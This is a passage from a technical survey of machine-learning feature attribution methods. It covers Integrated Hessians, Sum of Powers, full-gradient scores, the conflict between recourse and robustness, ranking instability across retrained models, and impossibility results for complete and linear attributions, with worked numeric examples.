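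Janizek and colleagues illustrate Integrated Hessians with a network whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on. The output is the same when both are on as when both are off, so Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0. Integrated Hessians gives each feature 5.48 and the pair −10.96 (−5.48 in each order), which shows that the features cancel each other out. They also found that, in a language model that rates film reviews, the adjectives in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" interact positively with one another. The fourth adjective lowers the rating by less than the first, so the interactions offset part of the adjectives' individual effects.

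In the loan model, the method splits the 12 points from the term x₁²x₂ into 5.33 (12 × 4/9) for income, 1.33 for history and 5.33 for the pair. Adding the terms for single features brings income to 13.33 and history to 10.33. Like Recursive Shapley, the method therefore fails the baseline test for interactions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn augment it in the same way, by assigning each synergy of at most k features entirely to its own group. The loan scores then become 8 for income, 9 for history and 12 for the pair.

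This repair breaks the link between the interaction scores and Integrated Gradients. With the original scores, splitting the pair's points equally gives back the Integrated Gradients scores: 13.33 + 2.67 = 16 for income and 10.33 + 2.67 = 13 for history. Janizek and colleagues use this relation to interpret a single feature's score as its Integrated Gradients score minus its interactions. Splitting the augmented scores equally gives 14 and 15 instead, which are the Shapley values. No method of order 2 can both pass the baseline test and preserve the relation. To pass the test, a method must give the pair all 12 points of x₁²x₂, so an equal split gives each feature 6, while Integrated Gradients gives income 8 and history 4.

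### Sum of Powers

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also construct a top-distributing method, Sum of Powers, as a gradient-based counterpart to Shapley-Taylor. For a monomial with more than k features, it starts from each feature's Integrated Gradients share and divides that share equally among the groups of size k that contain the feature. In a monomial with s features, each feature belongs to C(s − 1, k − 1) such groups, so a group T gets the fraction

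(sum of the exponents in T) / [M · C(s − 1, k − 1)].

For x₁²x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with baseline (0, 0, 0) and k = 2, the exponents add up to 4 and each feature belongs to two pairs. Sum of Powers gives the pair of x₁ and x₂ a score of (2 + 1)/(4 × 2) = 3/8. Integrated Hessians gives x₁ alone a score of 2²/4² = 1/4 and the pair of x₁ and x₂ a score of 2 × 2 × 1/4² = 1/4. The augmented version of Integrated Hessians gives the same scores here because the only synergy has more than two features.

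| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ and x₂ | x₁ and x₃ | x₂ and x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Recursive Shapley | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Using gradients does not settle whether single features should get part of a large interaction, and the choice can affect the results more than it did for equal shares. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂x₃, Integrated Hessians gives x₁ alone (100/102)², or 96% of the output, although x₁ has no effect unless both other features are present. Sum of Powers gives nearly half to each of the two pairs that contain x₁. Someone looking for interactions would therefore find two strong ones with Sum of Powers and almost none with Integrated Hessians.

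### Other weightings of the exponents

By Theorem 3, any other rule for sharing monomials would give another method, provided the scores converge. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest that a softmax weighting, where shares grow exponentially with the exponents, might be better than Sum of Powers. They don't claim their own methods are the best of their kind, and they see no clear "winner" among the rules.

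Some rules can be excluded, however. Suppose we share each monomial in proportion to the squares of its exponents. The resulting attribution method satisfies completeness, linearity, null feature and symmetry, and it gives the loan applicant 17.6 points for income and 11.4 for history. But consider the model

x₁(1 − x₂)⁴ + 4x₂

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Between these points, raising either feature never lowers the output. Expanding the product and applying the rule nevertheless gives x₁ a score of 1 − 4/2 + 6/5 − 4/10 + 1/17, or about −0.14. The squared rule therefore violates non-decreasing positivity, the axiom that repaired the uniqueness theorem for path methods. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 0.2 and the Shapley value gives it 0.5.

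According to that theorem, an attribution rule that passes this test must come from an average of path methods. Many rules do, including every weighted average of exponent shares and equal shares.

### What the exponents depend on

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn claim that gradient-based methods seem to offer "a more sophisticated means" of distributing synergies when the inputs are continuous. In their paper on the axioms of Integrated Gradients, they defend the exponent rule by counting how many times the model multiplies by each feature. For example, at (2, 2), x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ is a product of 101 twos, 100 of which come from x₁.

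This defence is less convincing at (1, 1000), where the output is 1,000. Multiplying by x₁ a hundred times changes nothing there, but x₁ still gets 990 points. It is true that x₁ equals 1 only in the chosen unit of measurement, and would be larger in a smaller unit. This also explains why the shares stay the same at every input. Rescaling the features turns (1, 1000) into (2, 2) and multiplies the monomial by a constant, so any method that satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance must use the same proportions at both inputs. But equal shares satisfy these axioms too, so the argument about units is no reason to prefer exponent shares.

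The exponents also depend on how the user measures a feature. Consider a model that predicts the volume of a cylindrical tank from its radius and height. The volume is πr²h, so with baseline zero Integrated Gradients attributes two thirds of it to the radius. If the data list the area of the base instead of the radius, the volume is area times height, and the area gets half, even though the tank, the baseline and the prediction are the same. Affine scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because it covers a change from metres to feet but not from radius to area. The Shapley value attributes half to the radius or the area, whichever the data list.

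Squaring a feature that is either present (1) or absent (0) doesn't change it, so the approval model x₁x₂x₃ could equally be written x₁²x₂x₃. Every possible applicant would get the same decision, but the Integrated Gradients scores would change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The difference comes entirely from fractional inputs that no applicant can have, such as half a proof of income.

Whether equal shares are too crude therefore depends on the question. If the user asks which features the output needed, x₁ and x₂ are equally important to x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, because the output is 0 if either is missing. The exponent rule is better for a user who cares how fast the output grows with each feature, on a scale that is meaningful in itself. Even then, Integrated Gradients violates demand monotonicity, so a feature's score can fall as its value rises.

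### Models with kinks

Gradient-based methods also need derivatives, which may not exist. The function max(x₁, x₂) has no derivative where x₁ = x₂. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), every point on the straight line between them has x₁ = x₂, so Integrated Gradients is undefined. The Shapley value still gives each feature 1/2.

Software may still return an answer. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that max(x₁, x₂) equals ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. If the software takes the derivative of ReLU at 0 to be 0, it gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. If the developer had written the same function as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁, the scores would be reversed.

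Integrated Gradients can also give very different scores to nearby inputs on opposite sides of the kink. At (1, 0.99), x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0, while at (0.99, 1) the scores are swapped. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the scores for networks with ReLU or max functions can change arbitrarily fast as the input changes. If the model's gradient changes at a limited rate, the scores do too.

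A common complaint about Integrated Gradients is that its scores on images are noisy, which researchers generally blame on sharp fluctuations in the gradient. Some remedies average the scores over noisy copies of the input. Others replace the straight line with a path that avoids the noisiest regions, but this loses the property that distinguishes Integrated Gradients from other path methods.

ReLU networks are not analytic, so Theorem 3 does not apply to them directly. Take the model ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output is 0 everywhere near the baseline, so every Taylor approximation is 0, although the output at the input is 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore replace ReLU with softplus, an analytic function that rounds off the kink:

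ln(1 + exp(αz))/α.

As α grows, softplus approaches ReLU, and the Integrated Gradients scores of the smoothed network provably converge to those of the original, as long as no segment of the line from the baseline to the input lies on a kink. In this model, the line crosses the kink at a single point, so this condition holds, and each feature gets 1/2.

Interactions are harder because the formula for Integrated Hessians uses second derivatives. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Applied directly to ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the formula gives 0 to the pair and about 0.15 to each feature, for a total of 0.31 instead of 1. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus, which requires no retraining. As the smoothing becomes finer, the scores approach 0.33 for each feature and 0.35 for the pair, and completeness holds again. But neither feature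 has any effect without the other, so the pair's synergy is the full 1, which the augmented version gives it.

The user also has to decide how much to smooth the network. A larger α approximates the original network more closely but may take much more computation. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues' upper bound on the number of points needed to estimate the integral grows with the square of α.

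Speed is the clearest practical advantage of gradients. Janizek and colleagues computed all the pair scores for 1,000 inputs to a five-layer softplus network. They estimated that sampling the Shapley interaction index with 500 features would take 1,000 hours, so they did not complete that comparison. Integrated Hessians was far quicker. They report that 300 points along the path were enough for the scores to add up approximately, and often about 50 were enough.

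Integrated Hessians was tested on a network that had learned a sum of 20 interactions between pairs of 10 features. The test measured how quickly the network's error rose when it was retrained without the interactions that each method ranked highest. Integrated Hessians did better than the methods without an axiomatic basis, and about as well as two methods based on the Shapley value, Shapley-Taylor and the Shapley interaction index. Because the task contained no interactions among three or more features, the test gives little evidence about which rule shares those out best.

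## Stability, recourse and completeness: properties that exclude each other

Section 2 derived the conflict between demand monotonicity and proportionality by comparing two uniqueness theorems. One can also prove a conflict directly, by finding a case in which no scores have all the properties in question. Researchers have done this for several properties that users care about, such as whether people can use the scores to decide what to change and whether the feature ranking stays the same after the model is retrained.

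### One score per feature cannot describe a linear piece

Many neural networks are piecewise linear. Their inputs fall into regions, and within each region the model is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, consider a property called weak dependence. An attribution method has this property if its scores may depend on the region's weights and constant, but not on where in the region the input lies. The plain gradient has it. Weak dependence suits people who want to know how sensitive the output is to each feature, since that sensitivity is the same everywhere in the region.

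Completeness in the usual sense rules out weak dependence. For the model F(x) = x with baseline 0, completeness requires a score of 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2, but weak dependence requires the same score at both points because the model has only one region. This conflict matters little, because anyone who knows the gradient can multiply it by the change in the feature to recover the complete scores. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore use a looser version of completeness, which only requires a fixed rule that recovers the output from the scores and the input.

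Even this version conflicts with weak dependence. With one feature, each piece of the model has the form wx + b, so two numbers describe the piece but there is only one score. The plain gradient gives 2 for both 2x and 2x + 1, so no rule can recover the output from it. Any other method that combines w and b into one score will also give two different lines the same score. The rule would then return the same output for both lines at every input in the region, which is impossible because the lines differ. The same argument applies with D features, where D + 1 numbers describe each piece but there are only D scores.

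Srinivas and Fleuret don't say so, but the squeezing step requires the scores to change continuously with the weights and the constant. Otherwise, one could store both w and b in a single number by interleaving their decimal digits. Dropping this requirement would gain little, since nobody could read such a score.

The conflict also arises when the rule only has to recover the change from a baseline and can use the scores at both points. It does not arise if the baseline and the input lie in the same region, because the constant cancels and the gradient is enough. The gradient is also enough if the network has no constants.

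Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, so it must violate weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a model that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With baseline (0, 0), the scores for three inputs in the second region are:

| Input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
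| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

They find this counterintuitive, because the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three inputs. But x₂ had the larger weight for two thirds of the distance from the baseline to (1.5, 1.5), so it contributed more of the increase. Someone who wants to know how the output built up from the baseline can reject weak dependence, while someone interested in the effect of a small change can do without completeness.

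### Scores for the constants

Srinivas and Fleuret keep both properties by giving up the restriction to one score per feature. They also score the network's bias terms, the constants that its neurons add. For a network of ReLU units with bias terms bⱼ,

F(x) = Σ xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ · ∂F/∂bⱼ.

The full gradient consists of the input gradients and the products bⱼ · ∂F/∂bⱼ. Both are constant within a region, and together with the input they give the exact output.

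The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), used earlier to show that the plain gradient violates completeness, has two bias terms, both equal to 1. At x = 2, the gradient is zero and the outer bias term contributes the whole output of 1. At x = 0.5, the output of 0.5 is the sum of 0.5 from the input, 1 from the outer bias term and −1 from the inner bias term.

A loan applicant can do little with knowing that a constant inside the network contributed 1. The bias scores also depend on how the network computes the function. If the same function is written as x − max(0, x − 1), the bias terms contribute nothing at x = 0.5. The full gradient therefore violates implementation invariance, one of the axioms originally used to justify Integrated Gradients.

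For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the input and bias scores into a single heat map, FullGrad. This again has one score per pixel, so they acknowledge that it can't have both properties. In their tests, FullGrad did better than Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient when they blackened the lowest-scoring pixels, because an image classifier's output changed less. But FullGrad discards the signs of the scores, which made it worse at finding the pixels to delete to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3. Srinivas and Fleuret advise users to choose how to process the scores based on the measures that matter for their application.

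### Recourse against robustness

Someone a model has turned down may want recourse, a change they can make that would alter the decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) defines an attribution as recourse sensitive if its scores point towards such a change whenever one is within reach. Suppose the person can move their input x by a distance of at most δ, and let T(x) be the set of inputs within that distance that would satisfy them. The scores must then be a positive multiple of y − x for some y in T(x), unless T(x) is empty, in which case they can be anything.

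This definition requires only that the scores point in some direction that works. The other property, robustness, requires the scores to change continuously with the input, so that nearly identical people don't get very different advice.

Fokkema and colleagues prove that no attribution method can always be both stable and useful for recourse. Apart from trivial cases, their theorem covers any measure of user satisfaction that depends only on the model's outputs before and after a change to the input. For each such measure, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties.

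The paper's running example is a website that accepts a profile photo only if the person stands out from the background. Let x be the background's brightness minus the person's. Suppose the website accepts the photo if x² is at least 1, and the user can change x by at most 1.5.

At x = −0.7, the user must darken the background, since lightening it gets them only to 0.8, which isn't enough for acceptance, so the score must be negative. At x = 0.7, they must lighten the background, so the score must be positive. If the score changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between. But every user in between can get their photo accepted by darkening or lightening the background, and a score of zero gives them no direction. So no method can be both robust and recourse sensitive for this model.

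In this example, completeness conflicts with recourse sensitivity even if we don't require robustness. With baseline 0, a complete method must give the only feature a score of x². At x = −0.7 this score is positive, so a user who follows it would lighten the background when they need to darken it.

Fokkema and colleagues also give a geometric example with two features, where the model accepts everyone outside a circle of radius 1. For a person inside the circle, the nearest exit is directly away from the centre. Along any line through the centre, the direction of the nearest exit therefore reverses suddenly at the centre. All exits are equally near there, and no choice among them removes the jump. This example only rules out the advice to take the nearest exit. If everyone could move two units, the same advice, to increase the first feature, would get everyone out of the circle.

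The popular methods did not show how to usefully change a photo whose person and background were equally bright. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored every pixel 0. SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative score, and one version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score. Following the SHAP or LIME scores would lighten or darken the whole photo, which does not increase its contrast.

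### When recourse and robustness are compatible

Attribution scores can be stable and also provide recourse if the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that every input on the straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted. Each rejected input then has a single nearest accepted input, which changes continuously as the rejected input moves. Fokkema and colleagues prove that if people can change any feature, scoring each feature by the change needed to reach that nearest input gives both properties.

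Linear models meet this condition. Suppose a lender approves applicants for whom 4x₁ + 3x₂ is at least 25. The applicant at (2, 3) has 17, and the nearest approved input is (3.28, 3.96). Her scores are therefore 1.28 for income and 0.96 for credit history, which correspond to 12,800 dollars more income and about one more year of credit history. This calculation treats earning another 10,000 dollars and adding a year of credit history as equally hard. Fokkema and colleagues use straight-line distance for simplicity and expect their results to extend to other measures of effort.

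For models with one feature, the paper gives the exact condition for the conflict. In the photo example, the conflict exists only when the most a user can change x is at least 1 but less than 2. If users can change x by only 0.8, those between −0.2 and 0.2 cannot get accepted. The score can pass through zero there without affecting anyone's recourse, so the plain gradient, 2x, has both properties. If users can change x by 2 or more, everyone can get accepted by lightening the background. A similar condition holds for models with several features if each person can change only one of them.

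The theorem therefore doesn't imply that every model has this problem. Fokkema and colleagues still expect it to be common, since it can arise for decision trees, neural networks and even a linear model with one squared term.

Robustness is the easier property to give up. Fokkema and colleagues say that recourse should come first if it is the purpose of the explanation. For nearest-change advice, the jumps occur only at exceptional inputs, but some people will always be close to a jump, and their near neighbours will get very different advice. It is more attractive to drop the assumption that an explanation gives a single direction. The website could tell users near x = 0 that they can either lighten or darken the background. It could also explain its decision in terms of contrast instead of brightness, and then advise everyone to increase the contrast.

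### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compare explanations of different models instead of different inputs. A developer may train a model several times on the same data with different random seeds, and then rank the features by their importance in each model. A common measure of importance is the average absolute SHAP score over many inputs. Caraker and colleagues want the ranking to be

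- faithful: if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts it higher;
- stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model;
- complete: the ranking orders every pair of features.

"Complete" here has nothing to do with scores adding up.

The three properties conflict when features are collinear (strongly correlated) and different models disagree about their order. Suppose one model gives income more importance than savings, and another does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one of them higher. If it puts income higher for the first model, stability requires the same order for the second, which is unfaithful to the second model. If it puts savings higher for both, it is unfaithful to the first.

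The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that some models disagree, so a critic should examine that assumption. Caraker and colleagues call it the Rashomon property, after statisticians' term for the existence of many different models that fit the data about equally well. They argue that it holds if two features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure is random and doesn't favour either. By symmetry, each feature then ranks higher in half of the models, so any fixed order is wrong for half of them.

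They also describe how the disagreement arises in gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the errors that remain. The feature that the first tree picks absorbs much of the signal the two features share, leaving less for the other to explain. In an idealised model, the first feature's importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is the correlation between the features, so the ratio is 5.3 when ρ is 0.9. In their experiments, the corresponding ratio of how often trees used the features was only 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. They say the formula is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

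Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In data from the lender Lending Club, applicants' ages had a correlation of 0.86 with the length of their credit histories, but the order of the two features was stable because age contributed three times as much to the predictions. Instability also requires some randomness in training. When Caraker and colleagues trained XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program, on all the rows and columns each time, 50 different seeds gave identical rankings. When they retrained it on resampled rows, the rankings became unstable again.

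Switching to a version of SHAP that accounts for the correlations doesn't help if the two features have equal causal effects. If the effects differ, the experiments give inconsistent results on how large the difference must be for the switch to help. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, the order of the two features flipped 48% of the time in one experiment and never in another.

The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, who checked its proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The check makes logical errors unlikely, but it can't show that real models meet the assumptions. The paper's account of earlier work is less reliable. It says that *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but that work names Integrated Gradients and SHAP as methods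 that have both.

### How often the order flips

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard benchmark collection. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if the order of at least one of these pairs differed from the majority order in more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20). Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The figure was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

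This criterion is easy to meet for a dataset with many correlated pairs, since a single pair is enough. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate is about 10%. (They put the chance of detecting such a pair at 60% in one place and 32% in another.) But by their own figures, a pair whose true rate is only 5% also has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they varied independently, the chance that at least one would cross it is 79%. The survey shows that some instability is common, but not that most rankings in a typical dataset are unreliable.

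The importance ranking of an individual pair of features can be very unstable. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, the largest perimeter and largest area of tumour cells have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time across 50 models. Caraker and colleagues also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants who were denied, 43% would get a different main reason for the denial depending on which model the lender used.

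### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, a method that trains many models and averages each feature's importance over all of them. The lender can keep using its existing model for predictions and use the others only to produce the ranking. Interchangeable features have the same expected importance, so they should tie in the ranking. DASH therefore gives up the requirement to order every pair of features.

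The averages are exactly equal only in the idealised case where each feature comes first in the same number of models. In practice, they nearly always differ a little, so the user needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues suggest treating the order of two features as unreliable if the difference between their averages is less than 1.96 times its standard error.

The number of models required grows quickly as two features become closer in importance. If the true difference in importance is Δ and the difference varies between models with standard deviation σ, about 2.71 · σ²/Δ² models are needed to rank the two features wrongly no more than 5% of the time. That is 11 models when Δ is half of σ, and 271 when Δ is a tenth of σ.

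In tests on artificial data, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate of correlated pairs from 16–19% to 3–4%, though the paper's summary gives a figure of less than 1%. For the perimeter and area of the tumour cells, the rate was still about 30% with 25 models. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper from the same group, reports that the method raised a measure of stability from 0.34 to 0.93 on the breast cancer data, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 on California house prices, where the ranking was already stable. A single large model with as many trees as the whole ensemble gave the least reproducible scores of all the methods tested, which supports the explanation that the instability comes from building trees in sequence.

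Whether averaging is the right remedy depends on what the ranking should describe. A medical researcher who wants to know which measurements predict a disease doesn't care about the quirks of one model, and if the data can't separate two measurements, a tie is the correct answer. But a refused loan applicant was refused by a particular model. Caraker and colleagues suggest telling such applicants that income and debt-to-income ratio are jointly the main risk factors. If the model that refused her relied almost entirely on the ratio, this would be a stable description of the training procedure but would mislead her about her refusal. Her explanation should give up stability across models that the lender never used. Caraker and colleagues accept this for developers who are debugging a deployed model, and advise them to report that model's own scores with a warning that retraining could change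 the order.

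## Why satisfying axioms does not make an attribution informative

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are both complete and linear, but these properties do not guarantee that their scores show how the model behaves near an input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of inferring this behaviour from complete and linear scores has a better worst-case guarantee than guessing.

### Reading a score as a test

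Bilodeau and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose the loan applicant wants to know whether slightly more income would raise or lower her credit score. She chooses between these two hypotheses by applying a rule to the attribution scores, such as "a positive score means that more income helps". The rule may use the scores of all the features and may involve a coin toss.

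Suppose the rule is meant to detect whether more income lowers her credit score. Its sensitivity is the probability that it reports this condition when the condition holds, and its specificity is the probability that it reports no such condition when the condition doesn't hold. Each is taken as the lowest probability over all the models in question. A rule that ignores the attribution scores and reports the condition with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, which add up to 1, while a perfect rule's would add up to 2.

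The same framework covers recourse and the search for spurious features. In that search, a developer asks whether the model's output near the input depends at all on a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark in an image.

### The theorem in one drawing

Theorem 3.3 assumes that the baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and that the class of models is rich enough to include models that behave the same near the input but differently elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy the second assumption. Under these assumptions, sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1 for any complete and linear method and any rule for reading its scores.

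A graph of the model's output against income, its only feature, shows why. The output is 50 at the baseline income of 0 and 58 at the applicant's income of 2. A straight line through both points rises by 4 points per unit of income. The applicant asks about incomes from 1.5 to 2.5. Since income is the only feature, completeness gives it a score of 58 − 50 = 8.

A second model's line also starts at 50, but it climbs to 60 at income 1.5 and then falls by 4 points per unit, to 58 at her income and 56 at income 2.5. Income again gets a score of 8, so she sees the same output and score for both models, even though more income helps her under the first and hurts her under the second. If her rule reports harm with probability q when the score is 8, it is right with probability q for the second model and 1 − q for the first. The two worst-case figures therefore can't add up to more than 1.

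Any local behaviour can occur with any score, because the line can bend outside the neighbourhood. If the output rises near the applicant but starts from 70 at the baseline, income gets a score of −12. If it starts from 58 instead, income gets 0, although the output depends on income everywhere near her. If the line is flat from 1.5 to 2.5 and starts from 50, income gets 8, although small changes in her income don't change the output.

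With more features, one can take a sum of one-feature terms and bend only the term for income. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value score each feature in such a sum by the change in its own term, so the other scores stay the same and give her no further clue. (With the definitions used so far, this step also needs the null feature axiom. Without it, a method could give income the model's gradient and give credit history whatever is left of the total. Such a method would be complete and linear, and its score for income would answer her question.)

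When SHAP averages over many baselines, changing an attribution score requires a larger change to the model. If only a tenth of the baselines lie outside the neighbourhood, the model's output at those baselines has to move by ten points to change the score by one point.

The plain gradient is 4 for the first model and −4 for the second, so a user can tell them apart. Bilodeau and colleagues show that users can answer such questions correctly from the gradient if the neighbourhood is small enough, but how small depends on the model. For example, a curve could rise at income 2, peak at 2.1 and end up lower at 2.5. If the user fixes the neighbourhood in advance and the class includes such curves, the gradient has no worst-case guarantee either. But only bends inside the neighbourhood can mislead someone who uses the gradient, while a bend anywhere between the baseline and the input can mislead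 someone who uses a complete method.

### How often the sign is wrong

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average for the one-feature models a·xⁿ − x. A complete score has the opposite sign from the model's slope at the input between 25% and 50% of the time. (The proof requires baselines that average zero, although the published statement omits this condition.)

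The errors occur because these curves can dip before they rise. For x³ − x with baseline 0, the score at x = 0.8 is 0.512 − 0.8, or about −0.29, but the slope there is 0.92, so raising x would raise the output. In general, for axⁿ − x with a and x positive, the score is x(axⁿ⁻¹ − 1) and the slope is n·axⁿ⁻¹ − 1. Their signs differ whenever axⁿ⁻¹ lies between 1/n and 1. If axⁿ⁻¹ were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, this would happen in a quarter of cases for n = 2 and in almost half for large n. The result therefore depends heavily on which models are chosen, and few trained models look like these polynomials.

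For each of eight datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks and tested attribution methods on 20 examples. The tasks were recourse and finding spurious features. On the image data, every method performed close to chance.

Bilodeau and colleagues plot sensitivity against specificity but don't summarize each method with a single number, so the experiments don't support a precise ranking. The image results show that attribution scores can fail at these tasks even on networks that weren't designed to make them fail. Because no method did well, though, the results don't show that completeness and linearity caused the failures.

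### What the theorem does not imply

Two preprints from 2026 misreport the theorem. Caraker and colleagues claim, as mentioned above, that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can "simultaneously satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata", and conclude that disagreement among methods is unavoidable.

Theorem 3.3 applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients because they are both complete and linear, whereas both descriptions would fit a conflict between axioms, like the one between demand monotonicity and proportionality. Methods can also agree without being informative. In the drawing, every complete method gives income a score of 8, which correctly measures how much higher the applicant's output is than the output at the baseline. That score doesn't help her decide whether to seek more income.

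The misreadings matter because they suggest that giving up an axiom solves the problem. *Prospector Heads* (2024), which introduces an attribution method for large models, reports the theorem correctly and names it as a main reason for seeking methods outside these axioms. In its method, for example, the scores of the tokens in a text don't have to add up to the model's prediction. Theorem 3.3 therefore doesn't apply to the method, but that isn't evidence that its scores are informative. Anyone who gives up completeness still has to show that the new scores answer the user's question.

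### Are trained models better behaved?

Bilodeau and colleagues measure sensitivity and specificity in the worst case over all possible models. A single pair of models with the same score and opposite behaviour is therefore enough to rule out any guarantee better than guessing. This doesn't mean that a user of real models would be wrong half the time, so the objection that the result tells us little about the trained models people use is partly right.

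With one feature, the sign of the score is reliable if the model's slope changes slowly enough. The score is the average slope between the baseline and the input, multiplied by the distance D between them. If the slope changes by at most c per unit, this average differs from the slope at the input by at most cD/2. So if the slope at the input is steeper than cD/2, a positive score for a feature that has risen from its baseline correctly indicates that the output is rising at the input. This is a simple case of Taimeskhanov and Garreau's result that limits on curvature keep complete scores close to the gradient multiplied by the change in each feature. No such limit holds for the second line in the drawing, whose slope jumps from about 6.7 to −4 at a kink, and ReLU networks have such kinks too. Even where a limit holds, checking that the slope at the input is steeper than cD/2 requires knowing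 that slope, which already shows whether the output is rising.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the user must already know about the model. It starts with the set of models the user considers possible, such as all decision trees of depth three. The prediction at x narrows this set to the models with the same output at x, and the explanation narrows it further to those that also have the same explanation there. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if this second narrowing lowers the Rademacher complexity of the set.

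Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of models can fit random labels. To calculate it, we draw n random inputs, label each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the model in the set whose outputs match the labels best. The complexity is the average quality of the best match over many draws. A set with only one model has complexity zero, because that model's outputs match random labels no better than chance on average.

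An explanation can rule out some models without being informative in this sense. A decision tree's output is constant except at its splits, so its gradient is almost always 0. A gradient of 0 at an input rules out only the trees that split exactly there, and the remaining trees can fit random labels as well as the full set can.

| Explanation | What the user knows about the model | Informative? |
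|---|---|---|
| Gradient | It is linear, with bounded coefficients | Yes |
| Gradient | It is nearly linear, but may have tiny, steep wiggles | No |
| Gradient | It is differentiable, with outputs between −1 and 1 | No |
| Gradient | Its slopes are bounded | No |
| Gradient | Its slopes and their rate of change are bounded | Yes |
| SHAP | It is a decision tree of any depth | No |
| SHAP | It is a sum of one-feature trees of any depth | No |
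| SHAP | It is a decision tree of limited depth | Yes, for large enough n |

The negative results for gradients are consistent with the gradient's success in the drawing, because Günther and colleagues ask what the user learns about outputs at randomly sampled inputs, while the applicant asks about inputs very close to her own. They expect that Integrated Gradients might behave differently from the plain gradient, since its path covers a larger region.

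SHAP also evaluates the model far from the input, so its failure on deep trees is more surprising. The SHAP scores at x depend only on the average output and on the outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A deep enough tree can fit any sample of inputs that share no feature value with x, using leaves so small that they exclude every input that does. The scores therefore don't constrain the tree's outputs on the sample. The same is true of sums of one-feature trees, even though SHAP gives each feature in such a sum exactly its own term's contribution.

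The positive result for shallow trees is weaker than it sounds. Its proof uses completeness, which means that the SHAP scores add up to the prediction minus the average output. The user can therefore work out the average output and rule out trees with a different one. But a developer could just report the average output, and scores that divided the total equally among the features would be informative for the same reason. So the proof doesn't show that the user learns anything from how SHAP divides the total. The definition also counts any reduction in complexity, however small, as informative.

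Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could publish more than the explanation itself, for example a guaranteed limit on how fast the explanation changes near the input. In the loan model, the slope for income at the applicant's input is 16. Suppose the lender adds that, with her credit history unchanged, this slope changes by at most 6 for every 10,000 dollars within 10,000 dollars of her income. She can then work out that earning 10,000 dollars more would add between 13 and 19 points (the actual figure is 19). Without the guarantee, she could not use the slope to put limits on the effect of a raise that size. Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods, without such additions, could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions.

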